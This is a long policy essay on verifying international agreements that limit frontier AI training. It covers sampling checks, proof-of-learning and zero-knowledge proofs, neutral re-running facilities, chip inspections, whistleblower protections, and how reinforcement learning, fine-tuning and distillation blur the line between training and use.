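The verifier does not have to check everything. If a share f of the records is false, a random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching it is therefore:

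P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one false record. The chance is about the same however many records there are in total.

The same formula gives the number of chip fingerprints to inspect. An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 2 × 10^21 operations in a 30-day month, so a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 4,800 chips a month. That is 4.8% of a site with 100,000 H100s. If the chips record fingerprints at random times, these are the numbers an inspector needs for a 95% chance of finding the run in a month's records:

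| Hidden run | Site with 100,000 H100s | Site with 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 61 | 620 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 61 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 | 5 |

A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy all the chips at the smaller site for almost five months, so any fingerprint from that time would reveal it. The method suits a rule about large runs because large violations are the easiest to catch.

The arithmetic assumes that the operator fixes its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The operator can do this by sending hashes of the records to the verifier in advance, as with network traffic. The verifier's choice must also be random and unpredictable. Otherwise the operator could keep honest records only where it expected a check.

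The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the false records they examined, the verifier would need about twice as many checks. Honest work could also fail a check. If one in a thousand re-runs of honest work failed, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the verifier would have to investigate a failure before accusing anyone.

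### What the developer has to keep

A transcript must contain everything that affects the result, including the code, the settings, the training data and the order in which the data was used. It must also contain the random seeds, which are the starting numbers software uses to generate apparently random choices. Developers already have most of this, though they may not normally keep all of it. The snapshots take up the most space.

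To resume training from a snapshot, the verifier needs more than the weights. A common arrangement keeps a 2-byte copy of each weight for fast calculation, a more precise 4-byte copy, and two 4-byte running averages of past corrections, which help determine the next change. That makes 14 bytes per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters:

10^12 × 14 = 1.4 × 10^13 bytes = 14 TB

A thousand such snapshots take 14 petabytes. Storing them would cost about €250,000 at the disk prices Cankaya and colleagues use in their estimate for storing network traffic, which is trivial for a company that can train a model of this size.

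But the number of snapshots also determines how much training the verifier has to repeat. A thousand snapshots divide the run into segments of 0.1% each, so re-running 300 segments repeats 30% of the run. More snapshots make the segments shorter:

| Snapshots | Storage | Cost of disks | Share of run repeated in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 petabytes | €250,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 140 petabytes | €2.5 million | 3% |
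| 100,000 | 1,400 petabytes | €25 million | 0.3% |

The last row would be difficult to achieve in practice. In a 90-day run, the developer would have to save 14 TB every 78 seconds, and training often pauses while the chips save a snapshot.

If training is exactly repeatable, the developer can keep fewer snapshots and record a hash of the weights after every cycle. When the verifier asks about a cycle, the developer recreates the weights from the last snapshot before it, and the hash shows that they match the originals. The verifier then has to repeat only that cycle. This shifts computation to the developer, which would have to repeat about 15% of the run to answer 300 requests if it had kept 1,000 snapshots.

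The archive is also a security risk. It contains the finished model, every earlier version and the instructions for making it, and the developer has to keep it for as long as the verifier might ask questions.

### Can a developer fake a transcript?

The idea of checking training by repeating parts of it comes from disputes over ownership. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for a company to show that it had trained a model rather than stolen it. The company produces a transcript of the training with snapshots, which a thief who took the final weights would not have. The checker then re-runs the training between some of the snapshots.

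Later researchers found that forgers could make transcripts that passed these checks without doing the training they described. Proof-of-learning also only has to resist forgers who use less computing than the original run did. That makes sense for theft, since a thief has no reason to forge a history if training a model honestly would take less computing, but a state that wanted to hide a violation might be willing to use more.

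In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. The transcript must show that particular data produced the weights, even if the developer can use any feasible amount of computing to deceive. To limit the developer's choices and so make forgery harder, they have the developer commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

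Choi and colleagues also found a way to test every segment without re-running it. Immediately after training on a passage, a model predicts that passage better than similar text it was not trained on, and the advantage then fades. They observed this in GPT-2 and in Pythia models, where the effect was clearer with a billion weights than with 70 million. A verifier can therefore run a small sample of the data declared for a segment through the snapshots taken before and after it. If the developer trained on that data during the segment, the improvement should appear in the later snapshot.

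The test can also put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier measures how much the model's predictions improved on unseen passages, and finds the level below which the worst 10% fall. About 10% of any skipped passages should also fall below that level, while passages that the model trained on should do so less often. If only 2% of the declared passages fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 20% of them.

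These tests, combined with some re-running, caught a wide range of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning. They used as little as 1.3% of the original training computation. But the experiments used small models, and Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust. Any efficient check will also almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Such a miss hardly matters for a compute threshold, which concerns the total amount of training, but it matters more for a rule against training on a particular set of dangerous documents.

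### Why honest re-runs do not match exactly

Two honest runs of the same calculation can give slightly different results, even on the same chip. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a chip that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among many circuits and can combine the parts in a different order each time.

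A verifier can use a fingerprint, or hash, to confirm that a snapshot is the one the developer originally recorded. But changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so unless training is exactly repeatable, the verifier has to compare the re-run's weights with the next snapshot number by number and allow some tolerance.

Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier work on proof-of-learning, which compares the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment:

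error = distance between re-run and declared weights / average distance moved

If the weights moved 10 units in both the declared segment and the re-run, and the two ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. A strict limit on this error causes false alarms, while a loose one makes deception easier.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for better limits in *TAO* by studying each operation in a model separately. A limit can be calculated from the largest rounding error that the rules of computer arithmetic allow, or measured by running the operation on several types of chip and comparing the results. On four types of Nvidia chip, the measured differences for language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical maximum.

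The researchers then tried to alter the models' results while staying within the limits. They never succeeded against the measured limits, which also gave no false alarms. Against the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on a language model with 8 billion weights.

Their method also reduces the work needed to settle disputes. If the two sides disagree about a result, they divide the calculation into parts, find the first part where their answers differ by too much, and divide that part again. If they use ten parts each time, they can find the disputed operation among 1,000 in three rounds. A third party then has to check only that operation.

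Yao and colleagues tested finished models, not training. In training, each cycle starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small differences can build up. Re-running short segments limits this buildup, but nobody has shown what tolerance would be both safe and fair for a run on 100,000 chips.

The alternative is to make the chips add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the slowdown at 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. At a $35 billion data centre, the lost capacity would be worth between $560 million and $2.9 billion. The slowdown could be much greater for large models that operators split across chips in certain ways, because the existing settings for exact repetition cut communication speed by 64–89%.

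Hardware faults would remain even then. Chips occasionally make undetected errors, about one in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to research cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that rate, 100,000 chips running for 90 days would make roughly 2,000 to 22,000 such errors. If the run had 500,000 cycles and each error fell in a different one, 300 random checks would include between one and 13 faulty cycles on average. An honest developer would therefore probably fail a test that required every check to match perfectly, and there is no established way to distinguish these faults from deliberate changes.

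### A neutral facility

Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can show the verifier its weights, data and code, and that the verifier will keep them secret. A rival state would have little reason to accept this.

Shavit proposes doing the re-running in a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The developer submits its files, the cluster repeats the chosen segments, and the verifier learns only whether the results match. Each side would want to examine the hardware and software first, and the cluster would need to be cut off from outside networks.

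*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and lists it among projects that would have to begin early. The infrastructure would resemble the sealed facility needed for checking network fingerprints, but would be much larger if it had to repeat frontier training. Repeating 0.3% of a run of 10^27 FLOP would keep about 1,450 H100s busy for a month. Repeating 30% in the same time would need 145,000, as many as a very large data centre holds. Just loading one snapshot of a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 175 H100s.

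The facility would also need chips like the developer's, since different types round numbers differently. It would have to buy new ones as developers moved to new generations, and both sides would have to examine those as well. Besides showing the verifier whether the results match, a re-run shows how long the declared work should take and how much energy it should use. This can reduce the amount of hidden work that a power meter cannot rule out.

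Trusted hardware inside the developer's own data centre could replace the neutral facility. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that records commitments to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats random parts of the work in trusted hardware. Training took 11–36% longer. For a model with 14 billion weights, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware's maker.

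### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for either kind of trusted hardware. It proves mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. The developer makes the proof on its own machines, and the verifier can check it without trusting those machines.

The developer first commits to its data and weights, so it cannot change them later. It then expresses the training step as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Many of these equations set a long sum equal to a certain value. A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier test a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, each with a random question, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that gave a false total would almost certainly fail to answer consistently.

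In the scheme described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the verifier receives fingerprints of the dataset, the rules, and the starting and final weights. It also learns the agreed budgets and whether the training followed the rules, but it never sees the training examples, the gradients or the internal state of the training method. The scheme comes close to what arms control needs, which is a check that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

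The problem is the cost of making the proof. Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs in 2023 because they could not efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of parameters. Xia and colleagues have now measured the cost of proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion weights, using an existing system called VeriLoRA on an Nvidia A100:

| Length of text | Time to make the proof | Compared with the step itself | Time to check the proof |
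|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times as long | 12 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 9,000 times as long | 18 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times as long | 40 seconds |

If proving a large training run took 10,000 times as long as the run itself, proving a 90-day run would take about 2,500 years on the same chips. Sampling would not help enough, because proving just 300 of 500,000 cycles would still take six times as much computing as the entire run. These figures are only illustrations, since the measurements come from a light form of fine-tuning that leaves most weights fixed, while training a whole model also means proving changes to every weight.

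Existing systems also convert the model's numbers into a form suited to exact arithmetic, so a proof of training covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Software mistakes can undermine a proof too. Xia and colleagues found that one published system still accepted a proof after they changed the model's weights, because its code did not tie the weights to the claim being proved.

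A proof about the finished model takes far less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves how well the model performs on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These timings leave out some operations that a complete proof would need.

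A longer training run does not increase the computing needed for the proof, because the proof does not cover training. For the same reason, the proof gives no evidence of how much computing the developer used, so it cannot be used to enforce a compute threshold. It is better suited to confirming that a model achieved the safety-test results its developer reported.

### What a proof of frontier training would still need

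Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs of the training itself could become practical if they covered only small random samples. Before training, the developer would commit to the starting weights, the dataset and a private description of the calculation. In every cycle, the chips would hash six intermediate results from each layer of the model, and taps would hash the traffic between servers.

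An auditor could later pick a cycle and a random sample of the numbers in its results. The developer would repeat the cycle on ordinary chips and then prove only that the sampled numbers follow from the committed inputs. By the same sampling formula as before, if 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, 4,605 random checks would have about a 10^−20 chance of missing them all. The proof would cover the chips' real arithmetic, including the rounding.

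The proposal estimates that all this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of the extra cost comes from making training exactly repeatable. Each proof could also include a running total of operations, so a developer could show that a declared run had stayed below a threshold without revealing the model's design.

Making the proofs is a separate cost. Checking samples from every part of one training cycle involves about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints, the small equations that make up the proof. The proposal assumes that 1,024 chips can process 10^9 of them a second:

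(2.6 × 10^13) / 10^9 = 26,000 seconds ≈ 7.2 hours

Three hundred such proofs would take about 2.2 million chip-hours, or 22% of the roughly 10 million used for the training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a mixture of challenges to bring the total below 1% of the training compute. A challenge can cover much less than a whole cycle, such as a single result in one layer.

No working version of this exists yet, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to correct the weights. Nobody has done this for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The proposal's first target is a model with only a million parameters, and failure there would mean redesigning the whole scheme.

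Another obstacle is that one of the main operations in backpropagation runs 23–82% slower when it has to give exactly the same result each time, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Engineers also need a reliable way to match the traffic on a cable to the numbers in the calculation, and the taps would miss the fast links inside each server.

The design covers only dense models in their first stage of training, at a single site. Many leading models are sparse, and developers put a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training material. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can extend the design to these cases, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. Until then, rival states that want to re-run each other's frontier training would need a neutral facility or hardware that both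 trust.

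## Inspectors, interviews and insiders

Human inspectors can start work without new chips, sealed facilities or cryptographic proofs. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language digest of Scher and Thiergart's report on verification, says that visits to count chips and install cameras could begin almost immediately with current technology. Ansari also considers inspection ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and that inspectors cannot watch a site continuously. Employees who report violations need even less equipment, though they may risk their jobs or worse.

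### What people on site can check

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the operator send a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and delivery records before an inspection. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the listed chips and photograph what they find.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s were missing, inspectors who looked for a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At five minutes per chip, the check would take five hours. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the 5,000 missing chips would reach the EU's threshold in about a month.

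A correct serial number does not prove that a chip is genuine. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that included deceiving inspectors about servers that were already gone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works. If doubts remain, a running chip could provide signed proof of its identity.

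A power meter cannot measure electricity that bypasses it, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They also suggest that inspectors visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants.

None of this shows what the chips are computing, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem under the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors could use physical measurements to tell such weapons apart. The nearest equivalents for chips are measurements of power and network traffic, but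 nobody has yet shown that these work at a full-sized site.

To learn more, inspectors have to read records and code. They can compare the job schedule with what the machines are running, ask why one job kept 8,000 chips busy for three weeks, and check whether its code trains a model. Wasil and colleagues would also have them interview key staff. These methods reveal far more than counting chips does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations. Inspectors would then need to be sure that it had seen all the code and could not be fooled.

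### Scheduled visits, surprise visits and resident inspectors

Scheduled visits are the easiest for an operator to accept, because it can put sensitive material away, assign escorts and keep most of the chips running. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. Removing a few chips for examination would add little to normal maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite an American supercomputing centre that replaced 0.45% of its AI chips a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year.

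Scheduled visits suit long training runs better than short ones. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes almost five months, so at least one quarterly visit would fall within it. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a day and a half and would probably fall between visits, so inspectors would have to find it in the records.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which the host may never have declared. It is more disruptive than a routine inspection because the host has little time to prepare, and more threatening because the site may be a military base. It is better at finding hidden chips than hidden work, because moving 10,000 chips out of a building takes time and vehicles, while an operator can stop a job in seconds.

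Resident inspectors are on site every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They learn what normal work looks like, so they may notice when something changes. At an AI company, they would also overhear research plans.

In a less intrusive version, inspectors stay at the gate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked under the INF treaty. Inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the vehicles or the factory. Similar checks could stop chips from leaving a data centre, but would not stop someone from sending out a trained model over a cable.

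Some checks do not require inspectors to visit the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that staff could carry a camera around the building under an inspector's instructions, but warn that AI-generated video could defeat this. The verifier could also name a chip and require its owner to deliver it to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would show that the chip was still in the country.

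### Using access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. They estimated that chips able to report their location securely were at least two years away. Until then, inspectors could count chips and watch the exits. Inspectors could also confirm, without needing new chips or access to code, that the cables between groups of chips were too slow for training.

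They would also use a short period of access to calibrate a power meter. An inspector would record the chips' power draw while reading the code to confirm that they are running inference. After that, the verifier would need only the power readings. Kimpson's single-chip experiment suggests that the inspector would have to return often, because the same permitted work can produce different readings from one day to the next.

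The argument is strongest for counting and locating chips. Inspectors would usually need at least some access to code and records to find out what the chips compute, and a rival state would be especially reluctant to show them these. Scher and Thiergart accept that their approach needs substantial political will. They propose building AI data centres away from military bases and other computing to reduce what inspections expose.

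### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty that includes these ideas. It aims to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, so its terms are much stricter than a government would need just to know about large runs. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. It would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be at a declared and monitored site.

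States would accept continuous verification of how the chips at these sites were used. The treaty's technical body could choose from resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, monitoring features on the chips, and re-running declared work. It could also limit the chips' speed or the connections between them.

If these methods did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and the verifier would check that they stayed off. The draft includes this requirement for cases where access cannot make up for missing technology. It is the heaviest burden the draft places on operators.

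The most sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but monitoring at the sites that worry rivals most might then depend on the least proven technology.

The host would have to grant access for a challenge inspection within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another country could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Both the requesting country and the host would have to approve the inspectors.

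The treaty's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As written, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself, which is a serious weakness. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

### Three inspections or seven

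In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Every visit also created an opportunity for espionage.

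Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a test. Seven random inspections would have a 14% chance of finding it, and three would have a 6% chance. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the agreement held if the watching state noticed at least one attempt in eight, or 12.5%, so seven inspections would be just enough and three would be too few. In practice, inspectors would use intelligence to choose the likeliest sites, which would raise each visit's chance of finding the test.

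The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the number of inspections was only one of their disputes. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could likewise end up covering only training runs that need a site large enough for satellites to find.

Inspections of data centres would be harder to accept than the nuclear test inspections that negotiators discussed in 1963. Inspectors can use a tremor to work out where and when to look, and they can search the ground for traces of an explosion. A secret training run gives no such signal, and the evidence is on the same machines as the operator's confidential information.

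### The IAEA's seals and cameras

The IAEA relies heavily on equipment that its inspectors leave in place. According to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues, this equipment includes more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, each with a unique identifier.

States can accept this partly because a seal or camera can account for nuclear material without revealing much else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that how often routine inspections happen depends on the type of facility and how much material it handles, so a visit does not imply an accusation. In return, states without nuclear weapons also get the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

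The IAEA also offers a model for handling the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read their instruments on site while the data centre's owner watched. The owner could check a random sample of the instruments for hidden functions.

Seals work best on things that should not move or change, so they would suit spare chips, meters and machines that are switched off. But a chip behind an unbroken seal can still train a forbidden model. The political bargain also differs from the nuclear one, because full nuclear inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to cover the countries that lead the field.

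The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because it at first concentrated on individual facilities, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It now considers a wide range of information about each country as a whole. Inspectors of AI training who visited only declared data centres could similarly miss secret ones.

### Managed access to chemical plants

Chemical companies have trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, in which the host admits inspectors but limits what they see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, which protects the rest of a commercial recipe. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

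This arrangement is much harder to apply to software. A chemical test can detect a banned substance without revealing what else is in the sample, but in a data centre, the code and job records that the host most wants to hide are often the evidence the inspectors need. Managed access would work well for counting chips and tracing cables, which inspectors could do with every screen in the room turned off, but poorly for checking what the chips had run.

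There is also little evidence of how well managed access works against a state determined to hide something. The Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, or governments may have thought an open accusation would do them too much harm.

### What insiders know

A large secret training run needs people to carry it out. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as maintenance workers and suppliers' staff.

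If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26%. Real colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they may share loyalties or fears. A violator would still have good reason to keep the group small, and AI systems that do more of the research could make this easier. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain involved, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

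Insider reports do not slow the chips and need not expose code or weights, but they work only if employees recognise a violation. An engineer would probably know that a training run was taking place, but might not know whether the company had declared it.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They suggest that whistleblower programmes work better if they offer money, protection, anonymity and advice, and have enough staff and funding. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds.

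### Legal protection in the United States and the EU

In the United States, whistleblowers' legal protection depends on what they report and where they work. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal statutes, including one for employees who reveal corporate fraud. Someone who reports an undeclared training run may not be covered by any of them. Protections are generally stronger for public employees, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but private companies build most of the large models.

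California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training jobs may not qualify. Keeping a training run secret is also not in itself a breach of the law.

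The EU's rules fit this purpose better. Scher and colleagues point to Recital 172 of the AI Act, which extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Failing to notify the Commission about a model above the 10^25 threshold is a breach, so an employee who reported it should be protected. These protections also cover contractors and suppliers' workers, who may be the first to notice an undeclared building.

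### Reporting on one's own government

An employee in a rival state may have no safe way to contact a foreign verifier, because the state can watch offices, phones and computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the verifier, whether or not they have anything to report. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length would not reveal who had talked.

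The two sides would agree on the interview questions in advance. An employee could also use a supervised computer to read the declarations about their own work, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. The employee could then say whether the declarations were true without showing them to the verifier.

Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. This would help protect secrets, but few people would admit to a violation while an official from their own government listened. Scher and Thiergart prefer neutral locations, with guarantees of anonymity and safety.

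MIRI's draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancel any contract that required their silence. It does not include financial rewards, which Scher and colleagues warn could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but do not know how effective they would be. A state could limit a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched group, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that no such project exists. A single credible report could still justify a challenge inspection.

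### Are inspectors spies?

Some inspectors might be spies, and even honest ones see more than the verifier needs to know. To limit these risks, treaties have capped the number of visits, kept inspectors outside the gate and let hosts cover equipment. IAEA staff also face criminal penalties for leaking confidential information.

Many of these limits would suit a data centre, which could also ban phones and storage devices. An inspector could not memorise a large model's weights but could remember a new training method, and might be able to pass on a valuable idea in a few sentences. Inspectors are therefore a much smaller risk in a data centre than in a research office.

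An agreement could let human inspectors count chips, trace cables and check seals, and leave the code to an automated reviewer or a sealed facility. Until both sides trust that reviewer or facility, if a host refuses to show its code, the verifier will have doubts that counting chips cannot resolve.

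## Work that blurs the line between training and use

Even when inspectors can read the code, they may find it hard to tell whether a cluster is training a model. This was easier when developers relied mostly on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. It says developers have since shifted towards reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to generate answers.

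### Generating answers to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a maths problem or a piece of programming. Software or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

A chip generating attempts for a model to train on does the same work as a chip answering customers. The work is inference if a customer reads the output and part of a training run if the developer trains on it. A developer might also store a customer's conversation and decide months later to train on it, so no instrument can measure how a text will be used after it is generated.

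Generation can take up most of a reinforcement-learning run. It needs only a third as many operations per token as learning does (two per weight instead of six), but chips work less efficiently when they generate text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training. Suppose that generation runs at 10% of peak and learning at 30%, and that the developer trains on a share k of the answers. Then:

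generation's share of chip time = (2 / 0.1) / (2 / 0.1 + 6k / 0.3) = 1 / (1 + k)

If the developer trains on every answer, generation takes half of the chips' time. If it trains on one answer in ten, generation takes 91%, and a verifier who looked at a random chip at a random moment would nearly always see ordinary inference.

The lower efficiency also makes it harder to estimate FLOP from chip-hours. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second would do 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% of peak but only 7.8 × 10^25 at 10%. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP lies between the two.

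### How much frontier computing goes into it

In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that developers generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, reported that major gains in ability were coming from increases in reinforcement-learning compute. A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) reported that Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind and Meta train their models, was now mostly working on reinforcement learning. However, one supplier's workload doesn't show how developers use their chips.

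*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the model it was built on. Digital Applied concludes that the same is now true at the leading AI companies, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

The leading developers do not publish the split, so outsiders don't know the true share, and it could change quickly. Epoch AI calls the data on scaling up reinforcement learning thin, and thinks developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. A verifier would be unwise to design a system that works only if the share is small.

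### Telling reinforcement learning from inference

Network instruments are the most likely to detect reinforcement learning, because the updated weights have to reach the chips that make the next attempts. Ordinary use of a model by customers does not require such transfers. A network limit of one gigabit a second would delay each full update of a trillion-weight model by hours, but some methods change only a small part of the model. An update covering a thousandth of the weights would take 16 seconds to transfer.

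Generation and learning can also happen in different buildings. When the developer trains on one answer in ten, learning needs only about a tenth as much chip time as generation. An accurate instrument at the generation site would register only inference, while the training would happen at a site about a tenth of the size.

An honestly kept log can settle whether work counts as training or use. Dean and Larsen class the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with safety tests and the company's own coding assistants. Their proposed log records whether each output feeds into training. To check an entry, an auditor would trace a training job's data back to the jobs that generated it. The auditor would need to see the code and the data, but not necessarily the weights.

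### Fine-tuning below the threshold

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small amount of specialised data. To fine-tune every weight of a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes:

6 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, and 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak would finish the run in about two hours. A small run can still matter a great deal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI after training, finds that fine-tuning removes the safety controls built into a model, although controls on the platform around it can survive.

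A meter for the whole site would probably miss such a job. On a site with 100,000 chips, the job would use 1% of them, far below the smallest share at which researchers have tested the whole-site power detector. Sensors on the chips would do better, but the telemetry classifier had its worst results on light fine-tuning.

Recognising the result is much easier. If the verifier has a fingerprint of the original weights, a spot check would show that the operator was running an altered model. The fingerprint does not show whether the change taught the model a company's returns policy or removed its refusal to help with weapons. To find out, the verifier would have to test the model or read the data.

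### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without a comparable training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak could do this in about 16 days. Even MIRI's draft treaty would not require the developer to declare a cluster of that size.

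When a developer trains a model on text generated by another developer's stronger model, instruments would correctly show inference at the stronger model's site and a small training run at the other site. They cannot show where the training data came from. The stronger model's owner has records of which accounts request unusual amounts of text, but not of what customers do with it. The other developer's log might list the dataset without showing who wrote it.

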